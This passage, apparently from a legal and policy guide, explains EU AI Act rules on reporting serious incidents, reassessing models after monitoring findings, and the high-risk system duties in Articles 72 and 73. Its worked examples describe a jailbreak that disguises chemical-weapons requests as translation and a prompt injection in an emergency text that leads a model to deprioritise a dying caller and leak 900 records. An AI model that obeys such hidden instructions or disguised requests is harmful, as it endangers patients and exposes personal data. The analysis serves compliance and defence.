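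The Code does not name a time zone, so a signatory outside Europe also has to choose one. When 6 March ends in Brussels, it is only three in the afternoon in San Francisco. The safe course is to follow Brussels time and aim for Friday 5 March, when more of the people who know the facts are at work. But a signatory that learns of an irreversible infrastructure failure on a Friday evening cannot avoid weekend work, because its report is due on Sunday.

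### Grouping incidents and keeping the file

If several similar serious incidents occur "within the reporting timelines", a signatory may include them in the reports on the first one, as long as it meets the first incident's deadlines. Suppose agents on the same model use the same method to break into two more firms on 10 and 17 March. The signatory could include both breaches in its 3 April update, which would save work and show the AI Office that they are connected.

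The wording could be abused. "Reporting timelines" could mean the five days before the first report, or everything up to the final report in July. On the longer reading, the report of a breach on 10 March, otherwise due within five days, could wait for more than three weeks. The Code does not define "similar" either. A death is probably not similar to a breach, even when one leads to the other. A grouped report can make twenty breaches look like one, so an assessor should check that it gives the date, harm and victims of each incident separately.

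Signatories keep the documentation for at least five years from the date of each document or the date of the incident, whichever is later. For an incident in March 2027, the signatory has to keep a root cause analysis written on 8 July 2027 until July 2032, but a 2025 test result added to the file only until March 2032. It is simpler to keep the whole file for five years after the date of the last document. Other EU law still applies, so the signatory may have to remove patients' details sooner.

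### How filings go wrong

The reports are staged so that the signatory can get something wrong on 6 March and correct it on 3 April. Engineers, and lawyers even more so, will often be tempted to wait for the complete story because they dislike sending a chain of events that they may have to correct. It is also a mistake to send an almost empty form on the fifth day just to meet the deadline. If the signatory already had the agent's logs and left out what they showed, it has reported on time but not to the best of its knowledge.

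Companies may also mistake a conversation for a report. When OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission in July 2026, officials expected more information to follow, according to The Indian Express. The Code has a similar sequence, with an early notice followed by details. But a telephone call meets Measure 9.3 only if it covers all seven items, and neither side may be able to prove what the company said. A signatory that has briefed officials by telephone should still file through EU SEND before the deadline.

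A signatory's statements about an incident can also contradict one another. Suppose its press office announces that a breach lasted "a few hours", but its first report gives six days. The AI Office will read both and may formally request information about the dates. An incorrect answer can lead to a separate fine, according to Mondaq. One person should therefore approve every statement about the incident, and each update should mark what has changed since the previous one so that readers can tell a correction from a new event.

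It is harder for outsiders to spot when a signatory declares an incident resolved too soon. If the signatory closes the customer's account on 1 March and considers the incident resolved, it may never look for the same fault in other products. It also stops sending updates, and the AI Office has little reason to ask why unless the file shows that nobody assessed the wider risk.

### What a report admits

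In recital (j) of the Code's chapter, signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Hennis thinks this removes a strong reason to argue that a doubtful event falls below the reporting threshold, because filing would otherwise look like a confession. The law firm act legal compares the principle to the data breach rules in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, where a notice does not automatically lead to a penalty, but adds that it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice.

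The protection covers only the act of reporting, and a report's contents may still show that the signatory broke the law. Field 8 requires the signatory to describe any failures of its safeguards. If the analysis shows that the signatory already knew about the fault and did nothing, the Commission can use that as evidence of a breach of Article 55. The Code does not provide immunity or lower fines for signatories that report themselves, and a recital in a voluntary code does not bind a court deciding a victim's claim for damages.

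Signatories can reduce the risk without hiding anything by recording facts and leaving out legal conclusions. "The filter did not recognise the request" is more useful to the AI Office than "our security was inadequate", and it does less damage in court. A signatory that is unsure whether an event qualifies as a serious incident can state in the report that it is filing as a precaution.

### What companies have published about their procedures

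In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute looked for published frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found none. The companies may have had internal procedures, and the AI Office may have seen them. The duty had by then applied to new models for several months, but outsiders could not tell how any of these companies intended to meet a two-day deadline.

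Anthropic had publicly promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protection than its second safety level. Google DeepMind had said publicly that it aimed to inform the appropriate authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Both statements concern what a model can do, so neither would have led to a report on an agent that deleted a clinic's appointments. The institute also lists voluntary reports on misuse from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

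OpenAI gave more detail in its answers to the institute's survey. It described thresholds for escalating a problem, designated response leads and staff on call in several departments. It can also withdraw a model version worldwide, and did so when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The Chinese developer Z.ai claimed it could do the same within twelve hours. It also reported a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster and a protocol for contacting the relevant government agencies within 24 hours.

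Those answers are the companies' own descriptions, and they are mostly about stopping the harm. Reporting needs some of the same things, especially someone on duty at night who knows whom to call. Z.ai was not on the list of signatories in September 2026, but the arrangement it describes is closer to what the two-day limit requires than anything the institute found in the five Western companies' published documents. An assessor can test a signatory's arrangements with a drill, by announcing an invented incident on a Friday evening and checking whether a usable first report exists by Sunday.

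### Learning, punishing and warning

Incident reports can help prevent future accidents or help an authority hold someone responsible for past ones. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim examine how nine safety-critical American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, pesticides and healthcare, collect such reports. They conclude that systems rarely pursue both aims, because the aims tend to require opposite designs. For example, many companies will not voluntarily report incidents to an agency that can fine them.

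Under the EU's scheme, the same institution receives the reports and imposes the fines. Providers must report clear cases, but they can lawfully stay silent about doubtful ones, and the definition of a serious incident leaves many cases in doubt. Providers also have a reason to write as little as possible in field 8, the field that other developers would learn most from.

The staged deadlines are better suited to warning the authorities while they can still act. Two or five days is quick for an incident that may involve several companies, and the seven items in the first report are roughly what an official would need to decide whom to call. Asking for a root cause analysis at that point would only delay the warning or produce guesses.

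The scheme does less to help developers learn from incidents. In the example, the complete analysis may not arrive until 9 July, 130 days after the signatory learned of the breach, and other developers may never see it. Measure 9.2 commits signatories to investigate causes to improve their own risk assessment, but it contains no procedure for sharing the lessons, and the Act's confidentiality rules apply to the reports. The AI Office could publish anonymous summaries, although with so few providers of systemic-risk models, readers would often guess which company was involved. Some companies exchange information privately. The Future of Life Institute notes an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but it found little information about how the companies use the agreement.

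The scheme is even weaker as a way to hold companies responsible, because the signatory decides when it became aware of the incident, which time limit applies and when the incident is resolved. The AI Office can check these decisions through formal requests for information, but only after it becomes suspicious.

Wei and Heim suggest separate systems where the aims of reporting conflict. American aviation has at least eight voluntary programmes through which pilots, air traffic controllers, technicians and others can report incidents. The EU could similarly keep Commitment 9 for serious incidents and add a protected channel for near misses, with the Commission agreeing not to use those reports as grounds for fines. Companies might then try to pass off serious incidents as near misses. The Commission could limit that by withdrawing the protection if any of the listed harms had occurred.

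The research also supports collecting reports from more than one kind of source. A study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the aviation authority's records. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of all reports and added details to another 7 per cent that others had already reported. A single main channel can therefore work well if others supplement it. The EU has the main channel but no comparable route for the hospital or the app maker to report the same event to the AI Office. Aviation also has an advantage that AI lacks, because pilots usually know what caused the incident.

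## Acting on what monitoring and incidents show

Signatories of the Code commit to using findings from monitoring and incidents to decide whether a model can stay on the market as it is. If new information undermines their reasons for accepting the model's risk, they reassess that risk. They may then have to add safeguards, restrict the model or take it off the market. The Act's own duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks is much less detailed, but it applies continuously throughout a model's life, according to the Commission's guidelines as quoted by METR. The deadlines below bind only signatories.

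### From a signal to a new assessment

Signatories choose the trigger points for the quick evaluations under Measure 1.2 and justify them in their Framework. A trigger could be a date, a jump in the number of users or a new tool. The triggers suggested in METR's template include the end of each phase of further training and just before the model receives new tools. These evaluations do not have to meet the Code's standards for rigorous testing, so they can help detect a change but cannot show that a model is safe.

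Their results, like those of monitoring and incident tracking, can lead to a full assessment, in which the signatory identifies the risks again, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It can reuse any earlier work that is still valid. For example, if users find a way round a chemical weapons filter, it would have to retest the filter but could probably keep its analysis of harmful manipulation.

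### When the Model Report needs an update

A signatory must carry out a full assessment and update the Model Report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its justification for accepting the risk "has been materially undermined". Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds in Measure 7.6:

1. One of the conditions that the signatory itself listed in the Model Report has come about.
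2. The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially, or will.
3. Its use, or the products built on it, have changed materially, or will.
4. A serious incident or near miss has happened with this model or a similar one.
5. Other developments suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate, for instance because better tests now exist.

The fourth example can include a competitor's incident, because a "similar model" need not be the signatory's own.

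| Step | Time limit | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Update after new information | "A reasonable amount of time" | The signatory becomes aware of the grounds |
| Update for a deliberate change to the model | Before the changed version goes on the market | |
| Regular update for the signatory's most capable models | At least every six months | Most naturally, the last report or update |
| AI Office's access to the update | Five business days | The update has all the internal approvals it needs |
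| Framework assessment | 12 months, or sooner if there are grounds | The model's placing on the market |
| AI Office's access to an updated Framework | Five business days | The Framework has its approvals |

Each regular update also requires a full assessment. A signatory can skip it if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, if the signatory will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every identified risk. These exceptions do not apply to updates required by new information, such as a serious incident.

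The five business days start only when the signatory has approved the update, so a delay in approving a draft does not breach that limit. The delay would count only towards the "reasonable" time for completing the update.

A signatory may also send a Model Report or an update up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it immediately sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the risk landscape. This delay is meant to make it easier to place a model on the market, so it suits an update that accompanies a new version, but hardly one that follows bad news about a model already on the market.

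### Restricting, withdrawing or repairing the model

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory proceeds with a model's development, supply or use only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Lack of proof that they are unacceptable is not enough. If the signatory cannot make that determination, or can foresee that it soon won't be able to, it takes three steps:

1. It restricts, withdraws or recalls the model, "as necessary".
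2. It adds safety or security mitigations.
3. It identifies and analyses the risks again and makes a new decision.

Signatories must take the first step only if it is necessary, but the other steps always apply, so a signatory that installs a new filter must still check whether the filter has made the risk acceptable. A restriction might mean new licence terms or closing a feature to some customers. Withdrawal ends further supply, and a recall also covers customers who already have the model. The two are almost the same for a model that runs only on the provider's computers, because the provider can switch it off, but neither can retrieve copies of a model that customers have downloaded.

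Measure 4.2 does not specify what happens to a model on the market while the new assessment is under way. If the reasons for the signatory's old decision no longer hold, that decision cannot justify continued supply. A signatory could argue that the old decision stands until a new one replaces it, but the stricter reading fits better with the Code's rule that its measures serve the assessment and mitigation of systemic risk. The stricter reading does not always require withdrawal, since a narrow restriction may be enough and a sudden shutdown could harm users such as a hospital that depends on the model.

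### A trick that gets past the filter

Suppose a signatory's model refuses to help with chemical weapons. In its Model Report, the signatory justifies releasing the model partly by citing tests in which the safeguards stopped 99 per cent of requests for such help. The signatory also states that this justification would no longer hold if a publicly known trick got past the safeguards in more than one in ten attempts.

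On Tuesday 7 September 2027, an analyst finds a forum post that explains how to disguise a forbidden request as a translation exercise. The analyst checks the logs and finds that 3,100 accounts have used the trick in two weeks. Nearly all wanted rude jokes, but 12 asked about toxic chemicals. The harmless uses still matter because anybody with a worse purpose can now easily find the trick.

| Date in 2027 | What the signatory does | Evidence for an assessor |
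|---|---|---|
| 7 September | Finds the trick and searches its logs | The analyst's alert, the search and the date of the first use |
| 8 September | Sends 200 dangerous requests without the trick and 200 with it. The model answers 2 and 124 respectively. | All 400 requests and answers |
| 8 September | Closes chemistry questions to customers it has not vetted | The decision, with the time, the name of the person who made it and the options rejected; the access settings before and after |
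| 17 September | Installs a new filter. With the original trick, 3 of 200 requests succeed; with new variants, 9 of 200. | The installation record and both sets of results |
| 6 October | Completes the new evaluations, 20 business days after the first tests | The new analysis, with reasons for reusing any older parts |
| 13 October | Decides that the risk is acceptable, reopens chemistry questions and approves the updated Model Report | The approvals and the changelog, which must explain how and why the report has changed |
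| 20 October | Last day to give the AI Office access to the update | Proof of delivery |

The trick succeeded in 62 per cent of attempts, far above the signatory's own limit, so the signatory cannot plausibly deny that its justification has failed. The full update takes 36 days, which seems reasonable here because the signatory limited the danger on the second day and the Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most rigorous evaluations. Taking 36 days would be hard to defend if the model had kept answering 62 per cent of the disguised requests during that time.

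An assessor should be cautious about a graph that shows fewer uses of the trick after 17 September, because users may have switched to another disguise that the monitoring does not recognise. New tests with variants the engineers have not seen are better evidence. If anyone used the trick to cause serious harm, the assessor should also compare the corrective measures in the incident report with those in the Model Report.

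General statements about practice are weaker evidence, such as Anthropic's statement that it regularly updates its usage policy and classifiers based on how people use its models. An assessor would need to trace one such change from the finding that prompted it to the test that showed it worked. A signatory's records of its key decisions should also show when it considered a finding and decided not to act. In September 2026 the Commission was already assessing AI companies' recent security improvements, according to Euractiv.

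### When a reference model loses its status

Some models are exempt from parts of this process because the signatory treats them as similarly safe or safer than another model, the safe reference model. Under Appendix 2, a model can serve as a reference for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

1. It reached the market before the publication of the chapter, or it has been through a full assessment that found its risks acceptable and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
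2. The signatory knows enough about its design, behaviour and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the signatory's own models.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

Under the first condition, a model that reached the market before July 2025 can be a reference even if it never completed the Code's assessment.

The signatory then compares the other model with the reference model. It must foresee no materially different way for the risk to arise. The other model must score no higher than the reference model on suitable benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The signatory must also know of no other difference, for instance in tools or safeguards, that could be expected to raise the risk materially. It allows a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information.

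Suppose the signatory in the example also sells a smaller model, and used the larger one as the smaller model's reference for chemical risks. Once the tests of 8 September show that the safeguards have failed, the larger model no longer meets the third condition. The signatory has six months, until 8 March 2028, to find another reference or apply every measure the smaller model was exempt from.

The repaired version of the larger model could probably become the new reference model, because comparisons under Appendix 2 are between individual versions and this one has been fully assessed. But the smaller model would then need an equally effective filter, or the difference in safeguards could disqualify it.

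The signatory may not ignore a known danger during the six months. If the translation trick also works on the smaller model, the signatory has grounds to update that model's report within a reasonable time, and Measure 4.2 applies immediately.

### Who has to act

Under Measure 8.1, managing the response to serious incidents is part of "systemic risk ownership". Signatories can fit this responsibility to their own structure, but the measure describes one arrangement that is sufficient. In that arrangement, senior executives who run the relevant business, such as the head of research or head of product, are responsible for managing the risk and the response. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not be responsible for those business activities, supports and monitors their work. A board committee or another independent body oversees all of this work, and someone such as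 the head of internal audit checks that the processes are adequate.

The head of product can shut down a feature the same evening but may lose revenue by doing so, which is why there is a separate risk officer. Measure 8.1 gives that officer no veto, so an assessor should look for cases in which the two disagreed and ask who prevailed. Small and medium-sized signatories need an executive to support and monitor the work, but the measure does not expressly bar that person from also running the business.

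In its public framework, OpenAI assigns oversight for EU purposes to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, its provider in the EU. Response teams investigate and contain incidents, but the document does not name the executive in charge of the response. It refers readers to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework for more detail on governance.

### When the Framework itself needs repair

A finding may reveal a fault in the signatory's method as well as in one model. If the translation trick worked because the signatory's tests covered only direct requests in English, its next model could have the same weakness. Under Measure 1.3, the signatory assesses its Framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the Framework or the signatory's adherence to it. Such grounds include serious incidents and near misses that probably indicate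 an unacceptable risk from at least one of the signatory's models.

The assessment covers whether the Framework is adequate for the present and the next 12 months, and whether the signatory has followed it. If staff skipped a test that the Framework required, the signatory must record this and the reason in the assessment. If the lapse could happen again, the signatory also needs a plan to correct the problem. The signatory then updates the Framework without undue delay.

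Published frameworks do not always explain this link. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind's framework 10 per cent for its handling of new risks discovered after release. The company promised to review its risk areas and capability thresholds at least annually, but did not describe how a monitoring finding would lead it to analyse a new danger. The assessment predates the framework's April 2026 revision.

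### How much room "reasonable" and "materially" leave

The Code's glossary defines neither word. The most useful limit on "materially" is the signatory's own list of conditions in the Model Report. In the example, the figure of one in ten settled the matter. With a condition such as "if the safeguards cease to be effective", the signatory could have argued that one trick did not make them ineffective. Signatories therefore have a reason to write vague conditions. The AI Office receives the Model Report around the time of release and can object then, before anyone has to apply the conditions.

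The safety margin also limits the signatory's choices. Suppose the signatory can accept a success rate of up to 10 per cent for attempts to get round a filter, and measured 4 per cent before release. If monitoring suggests the rate is 9 per cent, it is still below the limit, but a small error in the estimate could mean the true rate is above it. The signatory cannot wait until the rate exceeds 10 per cent, because Measure 4.2 also covers risks that will foreseeably become unacceptable soon.

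OpenAI's public framework is less strict than the Code about updating model reports. OpenAI promises to "determine whether to update" the reports on its most capable models every six months, while Measure 7.6 requires the update unless an exception applies. Under the framework, an update is also unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not "materially" changed. The Code's exception does not include the word "materially", and it mentions propensities and affordances as well as capabilities. If OpenAI gave a model access to customers' email without making it more capable, the framework's wording could excuse the company from an update that the Code requires. METR's template keeps the Code's wording. The unredacted Framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office may be stricter than the public version.

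It is harder to say how long a "reasonable" time is. The six-month cycle suggests an outer limit, since an urgent update should not take longer than a routine one. The Code says that updates after new information "should" be completed in a reasonable time, whereas most of its measures use "will". It sets no number of days for the most urgent step, restricting a dangerous model. A signatory has five business days to send the AI Office an approved report, but how long it may take to close the gap in its safeguards depends on what was "appropriate" in the circumstances.

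## When the rules for high-risk AI systems also apply

A systemic-risk model may be built into a product that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applications or ranks emergency calls. The company that supplies the product has its own duties to monitor it and report serious incidents under Articles 72 and 73 of the Act. Both sets of rules use the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) and set similar reporting deadlines, but the Act has no provision that lets one company's report replace the other's.

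A system can be high-risk under Annex III or Annex I of the Act. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, critical infrastructure and the handling of emergency calls. Annex I lists EU product laws, for example on medical devices, lifts and toys. A system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to check it. The rules start to apply on different dates for the two groups, and reporting duties are much narrower for medical devices.

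### Monitoring under Article 72

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements, for instance on accuracy, robustness and human oversight. Compliance with these requirements is easier to test than whether a systemic risk has become unacceptable, which is the question in Measure 3.5. A company that sells software for ranking emergency calls can compare the software's accuracy this month with the figure in its technical documentation, but the provider of the underlying model has no comparable figure for a risk such as loss of control.

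Monitoring must follow a written plan, which is part of the technical documentation. The 2024 text of the Act required the Commission to prescribe a template for the plan by February 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the EU's amending regulation of July 2026, replaced this requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. According to its recitals, the change gives companies more freedom to fit monitoring to their own organisation. Companies that must comply in December 2027 will have only three months to compare their plans with the guidance.

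Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has already published a guide to the plan. According to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides*, the guide describes a system that turns data into indicators, logs them and raises automatic alerts. It combines continuous monitoring with periodic tests, and recommends training the people who supervise the system. For the emergency-call software, one indicator could be the share of calls that dispatchers give a higher priority than the software did. If that share rose from 3 to 6 per cent in a week, the company would have a warning before anyone came to harm.

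Much of the monitoring data has to come from customers. Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system according to its instructions for use and to pass relevant information to its provider. Model providers have no equivalent right to information from the companies that build on their models.

Article 25(4) also requires the product's provider and the model's provider to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the product's provider needs to comply with the Act. The Digital Omnibus clarifies that this covers suppliers of AI models and makes breaches of the article subject to fines. An app maker could use the agreement to have the model's provider keep request records for longer. The article does not require the app maker to report incidents to the model's provider, so the model's provider would have to negotiate for that.

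### Reporting under Article 73

The provider of a high-risk system reports a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the member state where it occurred. If the provider does not know the exact place, the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* tells it to use the deployer's business location.

The report is due immediately after the provider has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. Article 73 also sets outer limits, which run from the day the provider becomes aware of the serious incident:

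- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms the shared interests of people in several member states;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for any other serious incident.

The article also mentions the deployer's awareness "where applicable". The more sensible reading is that this covers deployers who have to file the report themselves. A broader reading could start the reporting period for a software company as soon as its customer knew of the incident, even if the customer had told nobody.

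A provider that lacks some of the facts can send an incomplete first report and complete it later. Under the Commission's draft, for example, a provider that cannot tell within two days whether a disruption is irreversible should still file an initial report. Article 73 sets no deadline for the complete report, but the draft says that while the authority investigates, providers should respond to it within 24 hours.

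The provider must also investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before informing the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. According to the European Commission, such alterations include software updates, configuration changes, overwritten training data and modified logs.

This rule can delay a repair. A company cannot leave dangerous software running just to preserve evidence, but within an hour or two it can notify the authority, save a copy of the system and its logs, and then install the repair. If the software relies on another company's model, and the model's provider replaces the version behind its API that week, the software company may be unable to reproduce the failure. Article 73 does not bind the model's provider, so the written agreement under Article 25(4) should specify how long the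 provider will keep an old version available after an incident.

The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. National authorities must also notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it. The Commission may therefore hear about a harmful product before the provider of the underlying model does.

### Systems with narrower reporting duties

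For medical devices, Article 73(10) limits reports to infringements of fundamental rights. If a device contributes to a death, the manufacturer reports the death under the EU's medical device rules instead. Article 73(9) sets the same limit for Annex III systems if other EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on their providers.

The Commission's draft interprets Article 73(9) broadly. It treats all AI systems for managing critical infrastructure as covered by the reporting rules of two other EU laws, the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity and the directive on the resilience of critical entities. Providers of these systems would then have to report only fundamental rights infringements under Article 73. The draft's example of such an infringement is a system that decides where to cut electricity during a shortage and systematically cuts off poorer areas.

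On this reading, the two-day limit for infrastructure would hardly ever apply to the systems that run it. Article 73(9) depends on what the provider of the AI system has to report, and a software company may not have the same duties as the electricity company that buys its software. The draft also seems inconsistent, because an earlier passage explains when a disruption reported under NIS2 should also count as a serious incident under the AI Act. A signatory of the Code whose model contributed to such a disruption would have to report it within two days in any case.

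### What the deployer must do

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the system's provider, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The draft interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the deployer, and the draft suggests that a provider counts as unreachable after 24 hours without an answer. A hospital or ambulance service should therefore find out in advance whom to contact at the provider about incidents, including at weekends.

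Article 26(5) also applies before any harm has occurred. If a deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, the deployer must inform the provider or distributor and the authority, and suspend use.

### When the AI Office receives the report

Article 75 puts some AI systems under the AI Office instead of a national authority. These are mainly systems whose provider or its corporate group also developed the underlying model, but they also include systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Under Article 75(1a), which the Omnibus added, providers of any such systems that are high-risk report serious incidents to the AI Office within the same time limits.

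National authorities continue to supervise AI systems related to Annex I products and those that manage critical infrastructure. A company that sells both a model and an electricity control system built on it would therefore report to two different supervisors.

The AI Office must promptly forward the relevant information to the authority in the member state where the provider or its legal representative is based. For a company with its EU seat in Ireland, that is the Irish authority, even if the death occurred in Portugal. Article 75(1a) does not require the Office to inform the Portuguese authority, which might have to rely on the deployer's notice.

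If the same company developed the model and the system, the AI Office will receive both reports. The Omnibus does not merge them, and the Commission has a separate template for each. Until the Commission says otherwise, the company should file both, make sure the dates and descriptions of the harm agree, and cross-reference the reports.

### The two regimes compared

| | Systemic-risk models | High-risk AI systems |
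|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty | Article 55; details in the Code, for signatories | Articles 26(5), 72 and 73 |
| Object | The model, in any system that uses it | One AI system, in a use or product classed as high-risk |
| Who reports | The model's provider | The system's provider, or the deployer if it cannot reach the provider |
| Addressee | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | The market surveillance authority where the incident occurred, or the AI Office under Article 75 |
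| Start of the clock | Under the Code, awareness of the model's involvement | Awareness of the serious incident |
| Deadline | Under the Act, without undue delay; under the Code, 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Under the Act, immediately and within 2, 10 or 15 days |
| Follow-up reports | Under the Code, at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution | A complete report after an incomplete one, with no fixed date |
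| Monitoring | Under the Code, whether systemic risks are still acceptable, with a choice of methods and access for outside evaluators | Whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, according to a written plan |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover | The same for breaches listed in Article 99(4); national law sets the penalty for others |

The Act itself sets the time limits for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk systems, so an authority can hold any provider of such a system to them. Against the provider of a model, the Commission would have to argue that the delay was "undue".

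Article 99(4) sets a maximum fine for breaching certain duties. These include the deployer's duties under Article 26 and the provider's duty to have procedures for monitoring and reporting, but not the duties in Articles 72 and 73 themselves. A hospital that deploys a high-risk system and fails to pass on an incident can therefore be fined up to that maximum. A software company that provides such a system and has good procedures, but files a report two days late, faces whatever penalty national law provides.

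The AI Office has broader powers over the systems it supervises. Under the Omnibus, it can impose the fines in Article 99(4) for a breach of any applicable provision, including those the article does not list, and daily penalty payments until the company obeys certain orders. Providers of AI systems can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover for giving misleading answers to the authorities, according to Mondaq.

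### Start dates after the Omnibus

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of the rules for high-risk systems would have started to apply. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Its recitals explain that technical standards were late and that some countries had not yet set up the necessary authorities.

The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the deployer's duties in Article 26. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus did not change the text of Article 73.

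Digital Policy Alert therefore lists monitoring and incident reporting as applicable since 2 August 2026 for products under Section A of Annex I. Its separate entry, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement*, refers to a grace period. The stronger view is that the two articles have no practical effect yet, because they apply only to high-risk systems and no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. An authority that tried to punish a missing report from October 2026 would struggle to name the rule that made the system high-risk on that date.

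Many older systems will stay outside the rules even after the new dates. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. According to the Omnibus recitals, the date the first unit went on the market counts for all later units of the same type. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Software built on a general-purpose model may lose this exemption sooner than a conventional program, because its maker is likely to replace the model every year or so. Whether a new model counts as a significant design change will probably depend on how much the system's behaviour changes.

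The Omnibus removed machinery from the products to which Articles 72 and 73 apply directly, and obliged the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery regulation by August 2028.

### The Commission's draft guidance

Article 73(7) required the Commission to issue guidance on incident reporting by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September and accepted comments until 7 November. The draft does not cover reports under Article 55 and refers providers to Commitment 9 of the Code for those.

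Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission announced the consultation on its *AI Act* (2025) web page, which still had only the draft at the end of May 2026. A final version does not appear to have followed.

The draft is unfinished. A sentence on when to involve the bodies that certify products breaks off at a colon, and several lists of examples end in empty brackets. The Omnibus has also made parts of it outdated. The draft still gives machinery as an example of a product covered by Article 73, and it does not mention reports to the AI Office about high-risk systems.

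Some of the draft's explanations may still help model providers. For critical infrastructure, the draft treats the loss of essential records, such as patient data, as irreversible if nobody can reliably restore them. An agent that destroyed a hospital's records and backups could therefore cause a reportable disruption, whether or not data count as property. For property damage, the draft's main test is whether the object can still serve its purpose, and it suggests that the damage should exceed 5 per cent of the purchase price.

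Other parts of the draft do not suit models. It limits causation to cases where people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and excludes unexpected mistakes by users. If a provider of a systemic-risk model copied this limit into its own procedure, it might dismiss an ingenious criminal use as unforeseeable, although such misuse is one of the main reasons for Article 55.

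### Incidents with several systems or several steps

Fernández Ashman and colleagues object that the draft guidance assumes each incident is a single occurrence caused by a single system. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, automated trading systems reacted to one another and market value fell by nearly a trillion dollars within minutes. In a cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025, the attackers split their work into tasks that looked harmless one by one, and none of the tasks would clearly have been reportable under the draft. They call for the guidance to cover cumulative and non-physical harm, and for users, researchers and civil society to have a way to report incidents.

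It exaggerates the draft's legal force by saying the guidelines would become binding in August 2026. Guidance can show how the Commission interprets Article 73, but it cannot narrow the article. If several small steps together led to a death, the death is still one of the listed harms.

The Commission does not appear to have answered the criticism directly. Its draft guidelines of May 2026 on which systems are high-risk come closest. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the guidelines treat several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person, and extend this to agents that coordinate their actions. This would help with five agents that one company had assembled into a recruitment product, but not with competing companies' pricing programs, which nobody designed to work together.

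Article 72 goes slightly further by requiring monitoring to include, where relevant, an analysis of how the system interacts with other AI systems. A provider might notice a dangerous pattern this way and still not have to report it. Under the draft guidance, an incident causes harm only if the harm, in its concrete form, would not have occurred without the incident. Suppose two companies' agents each send a command that is enough on its own to shut down a water pump. The pump would still have stopped if only one of them had sent the command, so on a literal application neither company's system caused the shutdown. The final guidance could avoid this result by requiring a report from every provider whose system contributed materially.

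The objection about outside reporting is partly out of date, because Article 85 of the Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected infringement. But a researcher who has seen a harmful interaction between two systems may have no evidence that either company broke the law, and the draft includes no other way to report the interaction.

### A death and a data breach

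Suppose an Austrian company sells software that ranks emergency calls and text messages for an ambulance service in Portugal. The software uses a systemic-risk model through the API of a signatory of the Code. It reached the market in January 2028, so the rules for Annex III systems apply. The software is not a medical device, and the company is not subject to equivalent reporting rules under other laws.

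On Wednesday 1 March 2028, an attacker sends the emergency number a text message containing hidden instructions. The model follows them and gives low priority to a man with chest pain, who dies waiting. It also uses the software's messaging function to send the records of 900 callers to an outside address. On 2 March the ambulance service links the delay to the software and tells the company. On 6 March the company's engineers find the hidden instructions and the leaked records, and inform both the ambulance service and the model's provider.

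The leak brings in two more laws. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the organisation responsible for personal data normally has 72 hours to report a breach to the data protection authority. NIS2 requires essential and important organisations to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. On the rules as they stood in 2026, and assuming that NIS2 covers the ambulance service, the calendar looks like this:

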